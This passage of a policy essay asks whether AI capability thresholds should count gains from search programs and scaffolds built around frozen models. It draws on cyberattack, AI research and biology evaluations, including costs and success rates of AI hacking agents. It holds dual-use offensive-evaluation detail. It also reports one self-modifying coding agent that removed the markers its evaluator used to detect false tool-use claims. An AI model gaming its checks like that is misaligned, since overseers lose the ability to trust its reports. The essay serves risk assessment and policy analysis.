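Capability thresholds concern cyberattacks, AI research and biological weapons. How much the results from the circle-packing and coloured-grid puzzles carry over to these fields depends largely on how a searcher checks whether an attempt worked. In much of cybersecurity, a computer can do this in seconds. In AI research, the check may be a timing test that takes a second or a training run that takes months. In biology, it is usually a laboratory experiment.

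### Hacking contests on a $36 budget

Many tests of hacking ability are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or system. The evaluator only has to compare the model's answer with the flag, so it uses very little compute and is almost never wrong. However, an attempt that gets nine tenths of the way still scores zero.

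*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured what an attacker could do with such an evaluator and eight hours on one data-centre chip, at a cost of less than $36. The tests ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model, in an existing scaffold, without expert advice or help from a stronger model. On 36 tasks from a contest for high-school students, the model solved 58% on average with one attempt at each. The best method within the budget raised this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, or roughly eight more tasks.

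In that method, the model read the record of its last attempt after each failure and rewrote the task's prompt before trying again. This worked better than repeating the same prompt and took only one extra model call per attempt. More attempts and longer attempts also helped, with diminishing returns. In long attempts, the agent often repeated the same command without making progress.

Most of this gain requires a target that lets the attacker start afresh, such as a program on the attacker's own computer, rather than a login page that locks the account after a few failures. For targets like the login page, Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt, so the attacker can't try repeatedly or rewrite the prompt between attempts. An attacker can still prepare on practice tasks, but that takes more computing.

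The size of the gain also depends on using a single attempt as the baseline. Wei and colleagues report that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task when it tested o3, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Tests like these already count some of the gain. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and publish evidence that it has stopped.

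### What more tokens buy

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has tried much larger budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, alongside similar tests by the security company Irregular. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. An attempt at the full budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, 300 attempts at a task would cost the stranger in the simulated break-ins $3,000 instead of $30.

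Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If $B$ is the number of tokens, a straight line between those two figures gives

$$\text{success rate} \approx 5\% + 5.4\% \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{B}{2\text{ million}}\right)$$

If a framework set its threshold at 20%, this model would cross it only if testers used at least 14 million tokens. Doubling the budget again, from 50 million to 100 million tokens, would add about five more percentage points and cost as much as the first 50 million.

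These searches were simple. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study of seven benchmarks that reuses AISI's cyber data. Each attempt was one long run in a plain scaffold, which summarised the older history when it grew too long. The model was told whether it had succeeded, but not how close it was. McFadyen and colleagues kept the techniques simple to get a lower bound on what extra inference compute can do. A purpose-built search might do better, particularly if it had partial scores.

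A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows roughly as $T^{0.7}$ to $T$, where $T$ is the time a skilled person needs. A task that takes people ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

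Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. On coding benchmarks, by contrast, simple scaffolds added less to newer models. Both can be true, since training may make a scaffold's instructions redundant while making the model better at using a long run. AISI found that the trend in cyber ability for the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger token budget. A developer who extrapolates from tests at the smaller budget would therefore expect models to reach dangerous levels later than they would with the larger one.

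### Zero Energy and the base model

Changing the model has had larger effects than raising the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, nearly six times as many. Increasing the budget tenfold, to 100 million tokens, raised results by up to 59%, and a gain of that size would take Opus 4.6 to about 15.6 steps.

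A new model sometimes raises scores a lot within months. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* gives capture-the-flag scores of 27% for GPT-5 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out three months later.

AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, gives an even sharper contrast. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it has no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers:

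| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below 78% unlikely, since $0.78^{12} \approx 0.05$. Sol's failures are less conclusive, because a model that succeeds once in 100 runs would also usually fail every run of a small test. At $168 a run, an attacker would spend $16,800 on average to get one success from such a model. Many criminal groups could afford that, though it is 100 times the price of a run with the newer model. If Sol has no real chance of completing one of the necessary steps, paying for more runs would not help.

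Cheap tokens by themselves don't make up for a weaker model either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Someone could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But on the 32-step network, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was behind the best models of its time. These averages don't show how far the best of 71 runs would get.

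GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on that network for about $46 a run when Opus 4.5 was less than seven months old. AISI puts the overall lag of the best open-weight models in cybersecurity at four to seven months. An attacker who wants more ability may therefore do better to wait half a year for a new model than to spend that time building a search.

### Networks with a defender

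The Zero Energy results have some large limitations. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply repeat the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

An active defender can make attempts take longer. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network with 13 computers. Without a defender, it won in about four hours and took over 11 computers. When a second copy of Opus defended the network, the attacker still won but needed 12 hours and took over only six. Against a smaller defending model, the attacker needed less than five hours and again took over 11.

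The size of the defender's effect is very uncertain, because there were only one or two runs of each kind, and in another undefended session the attacker took over six computers in five hours and only partly succeeded. But the direction of the effect is what we would expect, since a failed attempt sets the attacker back more when somebody responds to it. Even very cheap success against an unattended copy of a network does not show that the same search would work against the real one.

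### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It based this on expert judgement and internal tests from the previous few days. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. OpenAI later estimated that its monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work it monitors.

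By 1 September, OpenAI had more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far fewer output tokens, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In separate expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them.

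These comparisons vary the model but not the search. OpenAI does not say what Sol could have done with a much larger search budget, or how much of Astra's performance came from its tools. The decision therefore gives no estimate of the gain from search. OpenAI did act while still in doubt about whether Astra had crossed the threshold, introducing restrictions 25 days before it concluded that Astra had.

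Outside testers reached somewhat different results. According to Constantin, AISI thinks that Zero Energy supports the Critical rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averaged 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation, compared with 85% for Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. OpenAI defines its threshold in terms of hardened systems, so the result can depend on which targets a tester counts as hardened and how long the tester lets the model try.

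### AI research: scoring speed and scoring training

Making a program faster is one of the easiest research tasks to score. The evaluator runs the program, checks that the output is still correct and measures the time. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, to speed up software that trains Gemini. The code determines how to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. AlphaEvolve's version made these operations 23% faster on average than the version Google's engineers had written, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The search took days, while engineers had needed months for such work.

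If operations that take up a share $f$ of training time become $s$ times as fast, total training time falls by

$$f\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $s = 1.23$ and a total saving of 1%, $f$ is about 5%, so making these operations instantaneous would have saved only about 5% of training time. A 1% saving would still be worth $1 million on a training run that cost $100 million. But thresholds for AI research concern the pace of the whole field or the replacement of whole teams, and fifty successive savings of 1% would reduce training time by only about 40%.

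An outsider could hardly repeat this gain, because it requires Google's chips and training software. Searches that improve large-scale training mostly help companies that already train at that scale. That fits Google's decision to treat its own rate of progress as evidence for this threshold.

New training methods are much more expensive to score, because the evaluator has to train a model with each one. Researchers use small training runs as a substitute, but a method that helps a small model may help a large one much less, or much more. A search can therefore find many methods that improve small models, but finding out which of them matter for large ones still requires an expensive experiment.

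METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) compared AI agents with human experts on seven automatically scored research engineering tasks. METR could divide an agent's time into many short attempts and keep the best. With two hours in total, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Today's models are far stronger than the ones METR used, so the human lead is out of date. The experiment still illustrates how fresh attempts can give quick gains that then level off, while the experts kept building on their earlier work.

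### Models that rewrite their own scaffolds

A frozen model can also improve the software around it. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own code and kept an archive of the versions that worked. The underlying model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its weights stayed the same. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

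The increase on SWE-bench looks less dramatic given that Anthropic got 49% from the same model with a simple scaffold. The comparison is rough because the task samples differ, but the search, which cost about $22,000, seems to have turned a poor scaffold into an ordinary one. That still matters if the person running the search couldn't have written an ordinary scaffold themselves. But the result is weak evidence that a model can keep improving its scaffold beyond what good engineers produce.

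Zhang and colleagues also wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools that it had not used. One version cheated and got a perfect score by removing the markers that the evaluator needed to detect these false claims.

Wei and colleagues tried something similar with their hacking agent. Qwen proposed new workflows for itself and tested each one on 54 practice tasks. It found workflows that beat the original, but the results varied a lot between rounds because the only feedback was an average score, which gives little indication of which change helped.

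Wei and colleagues' workflow could help with later hacking tasks, which makes it more useful to an attacker than the solution to a single task. It also shows that the fields overlap, because a search that improves a coding agent counts as AI research but may also make the agent better at cyberattacks.

### Biology: waiting for the laboratory

The public evidence on search in biology comes from harmless work. In a project published in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to lower the cost of making protein without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots tested them, and the model used the results to propose new ones. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method.

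This was outside search with a physical evaluator. Its score captured partial progress well, since a mixture that made slightly more protein per dollar scored higher. But the model received feedback only six times, with about 6,000 results each time, while a search on a computer can run for hundreds of rounds. Testing more mixtures at once helps when good ones are rare, but it can't replace a long series of improvements that each depend on the last.

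In *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, Singh, Lane and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer experiments to improve two enzymes. They tested fewer than 500 variants of each in four rounds over four weeks. One enzyme became 26 times as active under the conditions they wanted. They trained a small model on the results of each round, so the improvement did not come from frozen models alone.

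Goemans and colleagues use the term embodiment gain for improvements that come from connecting a model to physical equipment. In these projects, the gain depended on an automated laboratory and the staff to run it, which most people with a good model and a search program don't have. A commercial laboratory can also check what its customers ask it to make, whereas someone searching on a private computer needs nobody's cooperation.

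Computer predictions can replace some experiments. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) designed proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common task in drug research. Screening the designs with structure-prediction software raised the share that worked nearly tenfold. If that meant a rise from 1% to 10%, a researcher would have to test an average of 10 designs per success instead of 100. At the $200 per experiment used in an earlier example, the cost per success would fall from $20,000 to $2,000. The researcher would still need laboratory tests to find the design that works.

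A search that maximises the predicted score will also tend to select designs that the software scores too highly, and these may be unlike anything in its training data. Predictions are most useful for well-studied properties of single molecules. They are much less useful for judging whether a long project will succeed, because that also depends on manual work that no program can score.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave some of 153 novices access to AI models and the rest only the internet. Over eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the others completed the core laboratory tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Newer models may help more, and the trial did not involve outside search, but the results suggest that higher scores on written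 biology questions do not necessarily mean equal gains in practical ability.

Benchmarks also suggest that extra computing helps less when a model can't easily check its work. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget. Medical advice is quite different from laboratory biology, so this is only indirect evidence.

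### The three fields compared

The table compares the three fields on the conditions for gains from cheap outside search. The last row is a judgement based on the evidence above. The judgement for biology could change quickly if automated laboratories became cheap or predictions became much more accurate.

| | Cybersecurity | AI research | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evaluator cheap and fast? | Yes for capture-the-flag tasks and private copies of a system | Yes for program speed and benchmark scores; no for large training runs | Usually not; a round of experiments can take a week or more |
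| Is it accurate? | Exact for flags; a copied network may differ from the real one | Good for speed; small training runs can mislead | Good for direct measurements; predictions still need laboratory checks |
| Are partial scores available? | Rarely for flags; simulated networks can count completed steps | Usually | Often for one measurable property, rarely for a whole project |
| Are failures tolerable? | Yes on a private copy; a real defender may notice and respond | Yes, apart from the cost of computing | Each failure costs materials and time, and some could be dangerous |
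| What have people gained? | From 58% to at least 81% on easy tasks for under $36 | 1% off Gemini's training time; a coding agent's score up from 20% to 50% | Protein production 40% cheaper after more than 36,000 mixtures |
| How likely are large, cheap gains from outside search? | Likely where an attacker can practise on a good copy | Likely for small, measurable parts; unproven for research as a whole | Unlikely for now, except in steps that a computer can score well |

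## Arguments for and against counting the gains

An attacker who can practise on a good copy of a network can probably gain a lot from a cheap search program. It doesn't follow that a capability threshold for the model should count that gain, because someone other than the model's developer wrote the program and paid to run it.

### The case for counting

Goemans and colleagues make the fullest case for counting the gains. Most current safety rules are what they call model-level governance, which bases safeguards on a model's own abilities and assumes that training compute and data largely determine those abilities. They argue that such rules become less effective as more progress comes from other sources. Developers may fail to bring out what a model can do or fail to contain the abilities they find, and each ability they miss may cause greater harm. Outside search makes the first failure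 more likely, because no developer can try every program its users might write.

A hospital that loses its patient records suffers the same harm whether the attacker's model found a way in on the first attempt or the 300th. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. American aviation rules limit risk directly, by stating that the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers can't yet estimate risks that precisely, so they measure ability instead. If they leave out the gains from a search program that anyone can download, their measurements become a worse guide to harm.

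Rules aimed at a handful of companies work partly because few others can afford to train a leading model. Search has no such limit, because once someone publishes a good program, others can copy it for free, as Imbue did with Poetiq's prompts. But complicated scaffolds take expertise and computing to build and test, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge, and a copied evaluator only helps with the kind of task it was built for.

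The argument for counting the gains is strongest for open-weight models, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw them after release. The safety testing in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) already covers fine-tuning by a malicious party. It would be odd to count what an outsider can add through fine-tuning, which takes training data and some skill, but ignore what the same person can add by running a public search program.

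### Whether the base model sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues also state the main objection to their case: the base model still limits what any scaffold or amount of computing can achieve. Many well-known successes used models at or near the frontier. One was Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. If the base model matters most, a developer who tests it carefully is already measuring most of the danger.

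The evidence supports the premise. With the same evaluator and 10,000 tries, the Pythia models solved none of the problems on which Gemma-2B improved greatly. Attempts at Zero Energy consistently failed with GPT-5.6 Sol and consistently succeeded when Astra replaced it.

Goemans and colleagues reply that search can let more people reach a dangerous level of capability even if the highest level stays the same. Search does little for someone who can use the newest model freely. But a criminal group whose account the developer has blocked may be able to get the same result through repeated attempts with an older open-weight model, even if it pays many times the price.

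The objection also matters less when a developer is deciding whether to release a particular model. The weights are fixed, so differences between base models can't change the test result, but the scaffold and budget can still raise the number of simulated break-ins from two to thirteen.

### What unlimited search does to a threshold

The opposite worry is that a threshold that counted unlimited search would apply to nearly every model, and so would no longer separate the dangerous ones from the rest. A model that completes a task once in ten million tries will eventually complete it for someone who keeps trying. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a similar point about red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It argues that if the question is whether someone can misuse a model, the answer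 is always yes.

Fixing the actor's budget, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, solves most of this problem. If tries are independent and cost $c$ each, an actor with budget $B$ has at least an even chance of success when the success rate per try, $p$, satisfies

$$p \;\ge\; 1 - 2^{-c/B} \;\approx\; 0.69\,\frac{c}{B}$$

With a budget of $1,000 and tries that cost $1 each, $p$ has to be at least 0.07%. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries crosses the threshold, but one that succeeds once in 100,000 does not. As the budget $B$ grows without limit, the required $p$ approaches zero, so both models eventually cross.

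Choosing the budget still takes judgement, and the choice goes out of date. If running the model became ten times cheaper, the same $1,000 would buy 10,000 tries, and the required success rate would fall to 0.007%.

On live systems, the risk of detection may limit attackers more than money does. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss before its release. By extending a curve fitted to their results, they estimated that solving 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges would take 367 tries per task. They think a well-resourced group could manage that many when looking for flaws in open-source code on its own machines, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A budget for attacks on live systems therefore needs to limit failed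 attempts as well as spending.

### Who supplied the ability

When an expert has built the evaluator and divided the task into steps, a successful search may owe more to the expert than to the model. AISLE, a company that sells AI systems for finding and fixing software flaws, made a similar argument in April 2026, just after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (Fort, 2026) reported that small open-weight models could recover much of Mythos's analysis of its showcase flaws. It concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, into which people have built their security expertise.

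The small models had a lot of help, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a former penetration tester. AISLE gave them the relevant code and hints about what to look for. All eight models identified a fairly simple flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully recovered a subtler one in OpenBSD, another operating system, even though the prompt named the mechanism behind it. Semgrep, another security company, ran a test with less help. It gave several models tools and the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most attempts still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function.

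AISLE then wrote a simple program that scans a whole codebase without being told where to look, and published it for anyone to use. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the program repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw, even with very small models. According to the review, AISLE did not claim to have found the OpenBSD flaw this way and never tested whether the small models could build a working attack.

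The hint about OpenBSD came from people who already knew the answer. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw couldn't get such a hint, so a capability test should leave it out. But the attacker can download AISLE's program, so the test should include that, no matter whose expertise went into it. Expert help is a reason to discount a result only when attackers couldn't get the same help.

### Comparing with an older free model

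A more general way to test the expert's contribution is to run the same search with an older model that anyone can already download, and count only the difference. With $P$ as before, this is

$$\text{added by the release} = P(m_{\text{new}}, s, b) - P(m_{\text{old}}, s, b)$$

The stranger's program completed thirteen simulated break-ins with the new model. If it also completes thirteen with the older model, the new release adds nothing to what the stranger could do on these tasks. If it completes four with the older model, the release adds nine. This comparison measures only what changes when the new model becomes available, so it doesn't require dividing the credit between model and search.

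This is a version of marginal risk, the extra risk a model creates beyond what existing technology allows. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024) proposed a framework for assessing this risk in open models, and found too little research to estimate it well for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, assuming an adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but gave the other open models neither the extra training nor the same tools. That underestimates the other models and exaggerates the difference, so it doesn't undermine OpenAI's conclusion that the difference was small. A developer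 that ran a search only on its new model would make the same mistake, and might attribute to that model a gain that any recent model would have shown.

The larger problem is that the older model keeps getting better. Suppose five companies in turn release open-weight models that complete two, four, six, eight and ten of the break-ins. Each release adds only two, but after the fifth, anyone can complete ten, the number that was supposed to trigger stronger safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes the most dangerous models already available or predates modern AI, such as the technology of 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery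 slope to compare each open-weight release with the last.

Competition makes this worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports that some companies now measure risk relative to their competitors' models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But it warns that if companies could also include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expected the others to. The baseline is also catching up with the frontier in cybersecurity. AISI estimates that the best open-weight models lag the frontier there by four to seven months, down from six to ten during most of 2025.

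The difference is still worth measuring because it isolates what one release changes, but it can't replace the total. Wallace and colleagues found that their comparison favoured release, but they also recommend considering absolute risk, because a series of small increases could take open models past a threshold unnoticed.

### Safety as a property of use

In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, safety depends on where and how people use a model. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may be an ordinary message asking someone to follow a link, and the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places such as email scanners. McDermid, Jia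 and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that traditional safety engineering similarly assesses a system in its context of use.

This suggests that the duties for outside search belong to whoever chose the target, built the evaluator and ran the program. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues add in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* that developer liability for what people generate with modified models would fall hardest on developers who release open models, because they can't control the modifications.

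A direct reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. Some safety measures work best on the model and others on the system or its use, so people have to decide case by case. For example, a model's developer can decide whether to release the weights, which no one who later deploys or uses the model can do.

The essay also supports leaving search out of tests less strongly than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teams to find out what the latest models let attackers do, so that defenders have early warning. They say testers may need to build better attack tools to do this, and a search program around a frozen model is such a tool. Their argument is about who should act on the result, and it is compatible with measuring the gain.

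If duties fell only on those who build systems, they would reach law-abiding businesses but not attackers. Even among businesses, this could backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a game in which a company makes a general model, a second business adapts it, and the two share the revenue. The following numbers illustrate the simplest version. The maker supplies safety $x$ at a cost of $x^2$, the business adds $y$ at a cost of $y^2$, and they split revenue of $4(x+y)$ equally. Each then earns

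$$U_{\text{maker}} = 2(x+y) - x^2, \qquad U_{\text{business}} = 2(x+y) - y^2$$

Without a rule, the maker and the business each do best by supplying 1 unit of safety, for a total of 2. Suppose the law requires the business to deliver a total of at least 1.8. The maker can then supply nothing, because the business will supply all 1.8 and still earn a small profit. The maker's profit rises from 3 to 3.6, and total safety falls from 2 to 1.8. If the law also requires the maker to supply at least 1, the total returns to 2.

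Laufer and colleagues find that this backfiring happens under a wide range of conditions, and that suitable standards for both companies can work better than rules for only one. Their model doesn't cover criminals who ignore both rules, but it is a good reason not to treat duties on system builders as a substitute for duties on model developers. Goemans and colleagues also want duties on both. They would give some responsibility to the provider of a product that is much more capable than its base model, though they admit that it is hard to find those few providers among a huge number.

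### Narrow gains and broad thresholds

Thresholds usually describe broad abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, while a search usually improves one result that a computer can score. Bhan and colleagues, for instance, ran a new search for each grid size. A developer could reasonably object that thirteen successes on tasks with a perfect evaluator do not amount to a general ability to attack networks.

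How much this matters depends on the steps that search can't improve. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and a single failure ends it. The whole attack then succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. If search raises nine of the steps to 99%, the chance becomes

$$0.99^9 \times 0.5 \approx 46\%$$

Together, the narrow gains on nine steps of the attack amount to a broad one. But if the remaining step had only a 1% chance of success, the whole attack could succeed at most 1% of the time, however good the search. In biology, that step is often in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a would-be bioterrorist still has to obtain materials, culture cells safely and spread the result.

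Success on short tasks also overstates broader ability. AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but matched only the older Opus 4.5 on long attacks against simulated networks. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks, and neither comparison involved an elaborate search. The results still suggest that testers should run searches on complete attacks where they can, rather than add up gains from separate exercises.

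Some thresholds are narrow enough for a single search to matter. A working attack on one widely used program could cause severe harm even if the model was mediocre at everything else. A search can also improve a scaffold that works on many tasks. For example, Wei and colleagues' search found better workflows for a hacking agent.

### The cost and danger of looking

Companies often leave out expensive tests. In March 2025, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* reported that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions fine-tuned for specific dangerous tasks, and that there was limited evidence it was doing so. OpenAI tested such versions of gpt-oss a few months later, but said it lacked the capacity to do the same for every comparison model.

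Search costs less than that, but the total can still be large. At AISI's average of $10 for a long attempt, 300 attempts at each of twenty tasks would cost $60,000. Fifty sets of tasks would cost $3 million, not counting the cost of building the evaluators. A tester has to cover many possible attacks, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Even so, a developer can hardly argue that a search is too expensive to run before release if a stranger can run it for $600 afterwards. The cost objection is much stronger for searches that only a government could afford.

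Delaying a release also does harm, because useful models help many people, including those who defend networks. In 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restricting AI companies cuts off beneficial uses to stop a few criminals. They add that restrictions gain only a few months, since open-weight models are close behind. They would rather spend money on resilience, such as finding flaws in the systems of hospitals and schools and screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they accept that restricting access may help in the short run. A few months can be long enough to repair a known flaw, and a search run before release could show defenders which flaws to repair first.

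The testers' own tools can also be dangerous. OpenAI kept its fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss private and described its methods only in general terms. In biology, it tested mostly on harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. Search has the same problem, because an evaluator that could reliably score weapon designs would be worth stealing. AISLE, however, published its scanning program so that defenders could use it. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in cybersecurity generally think it is better for everyone to have attack tools than for only attackers to have them. That view is much harder to apply to biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software.

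### Facts and the burden of proof

Several of these disagreements are about facts, so better measurements would change the minds of reasonable people on both sides. Testers can measure how much a given search adds to a new model and to an older one, what it costs, and whether the gain carries over to a complete attack.

Other disagreements would remain. Suppose there is a probability $q$ that a model with outside search is over a threshold. Let $L$ be the expected loss from releasing it with ordinary safeguards if it is over, and $K$ the cost of stronger safeguards if it is not. Stronger safeguards are worthwhile when

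$$qL > (1-q)K$$

At $q = 10\%$, this requires $L$ to be more than nine times $K$. Two people can agree on $q$ and still disagree because one worries more about a rare disaster and the other about lost benefits. Before anyone has run the search, $q$ is largely a guess, and the burden of proof determines what happens in the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that those who want restrictions must justify them. They think a rule against harm that has not yet happened needs stronger justification, particularly when it restricts companies not directly responsible for the harm and when less restrictive measures exist. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, similarly argues that governments should not create new rules for AI until they understand its marginal risks.

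Others put the burden on developers, mainly because developers know the most about their models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning in several proposals, including one that would have companies present structured safety cases to regulators. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a legal argument for it, based on Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand tried to reopen the Nuclear Tests case. Weeramantry thought it logical to shift the burden when damage might be irreversible and the party threatening it held most of the information.

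*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that demanding strong evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. This is a particular danger with outside search. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer has little reason to build the best possible attack tool around its own model, because it might then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing something useful to attackers. If regulators require proof of a gain before they require a search, developers, who are best placed to produce that proof, have an incentive not to search.

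Requiring a developer to run a search and publish the result is much less burdensome than requiring it to hold back the model until the search finds nothing. The first requirement therefore needs less justification, and even Kapoor and Narayanan support requirements for transparency and auditing. It is harder to agree on what to do with a model that nobody has tested this way. If critics bear the burden of proof, the twenty-break-in model remains under its threshold until someone demonstrates ten successes. The developer can still respond to that demonstration if the model is hosted, but if the weights are open, the first convincing proof may come from a stranger who already has a copy.

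## Six ways to write the threshold, compared on one example

If a developer doesn't want to learn from an outsider that its model has crossed a capability threshold, it has to decide beforehand what the threshold counts. It could choose among at least six rules, which can give different results for the same model.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks, and its framework requires stronger safeguards if the model can complete 50% of them. The scores here are invented. With one attempt per task, the model completes 20% in its standard settings and 38% in the best scaffold available on the day of the test. A search program that can spend up to $1,000 per task completes 47%, and one that can spend up to $100,000 completes 61%. Outsiders keep improving their programs, so the score at $1,000 rises by one percentage point a month, although the model's weights stay the same.

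The six rules are:

1. Standard settings: the developer tests the model as ordinary users get it.
2. Best scaffold: the developer uses the best scaffold available on the day of the test.
3. Budget: the developer allows any search that a named actor could afford.
4. Margin: the developer adds a safety margin, here ten points, to the result of the budget test.
5. Retest: the developer repeats the budget test on set dates and after certain technical changes.
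6. Builder: anyone who builds a much stronger system from the model has a duty to assess it and make it safe.

| Rule | Score to compare with 50% | Has the model crossed? | Maximum model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 20% | No | $100 |
| Best scaffold | 38% | No | $1,000 |
| Budget of $1,000 | 47% | No | $100,000 |
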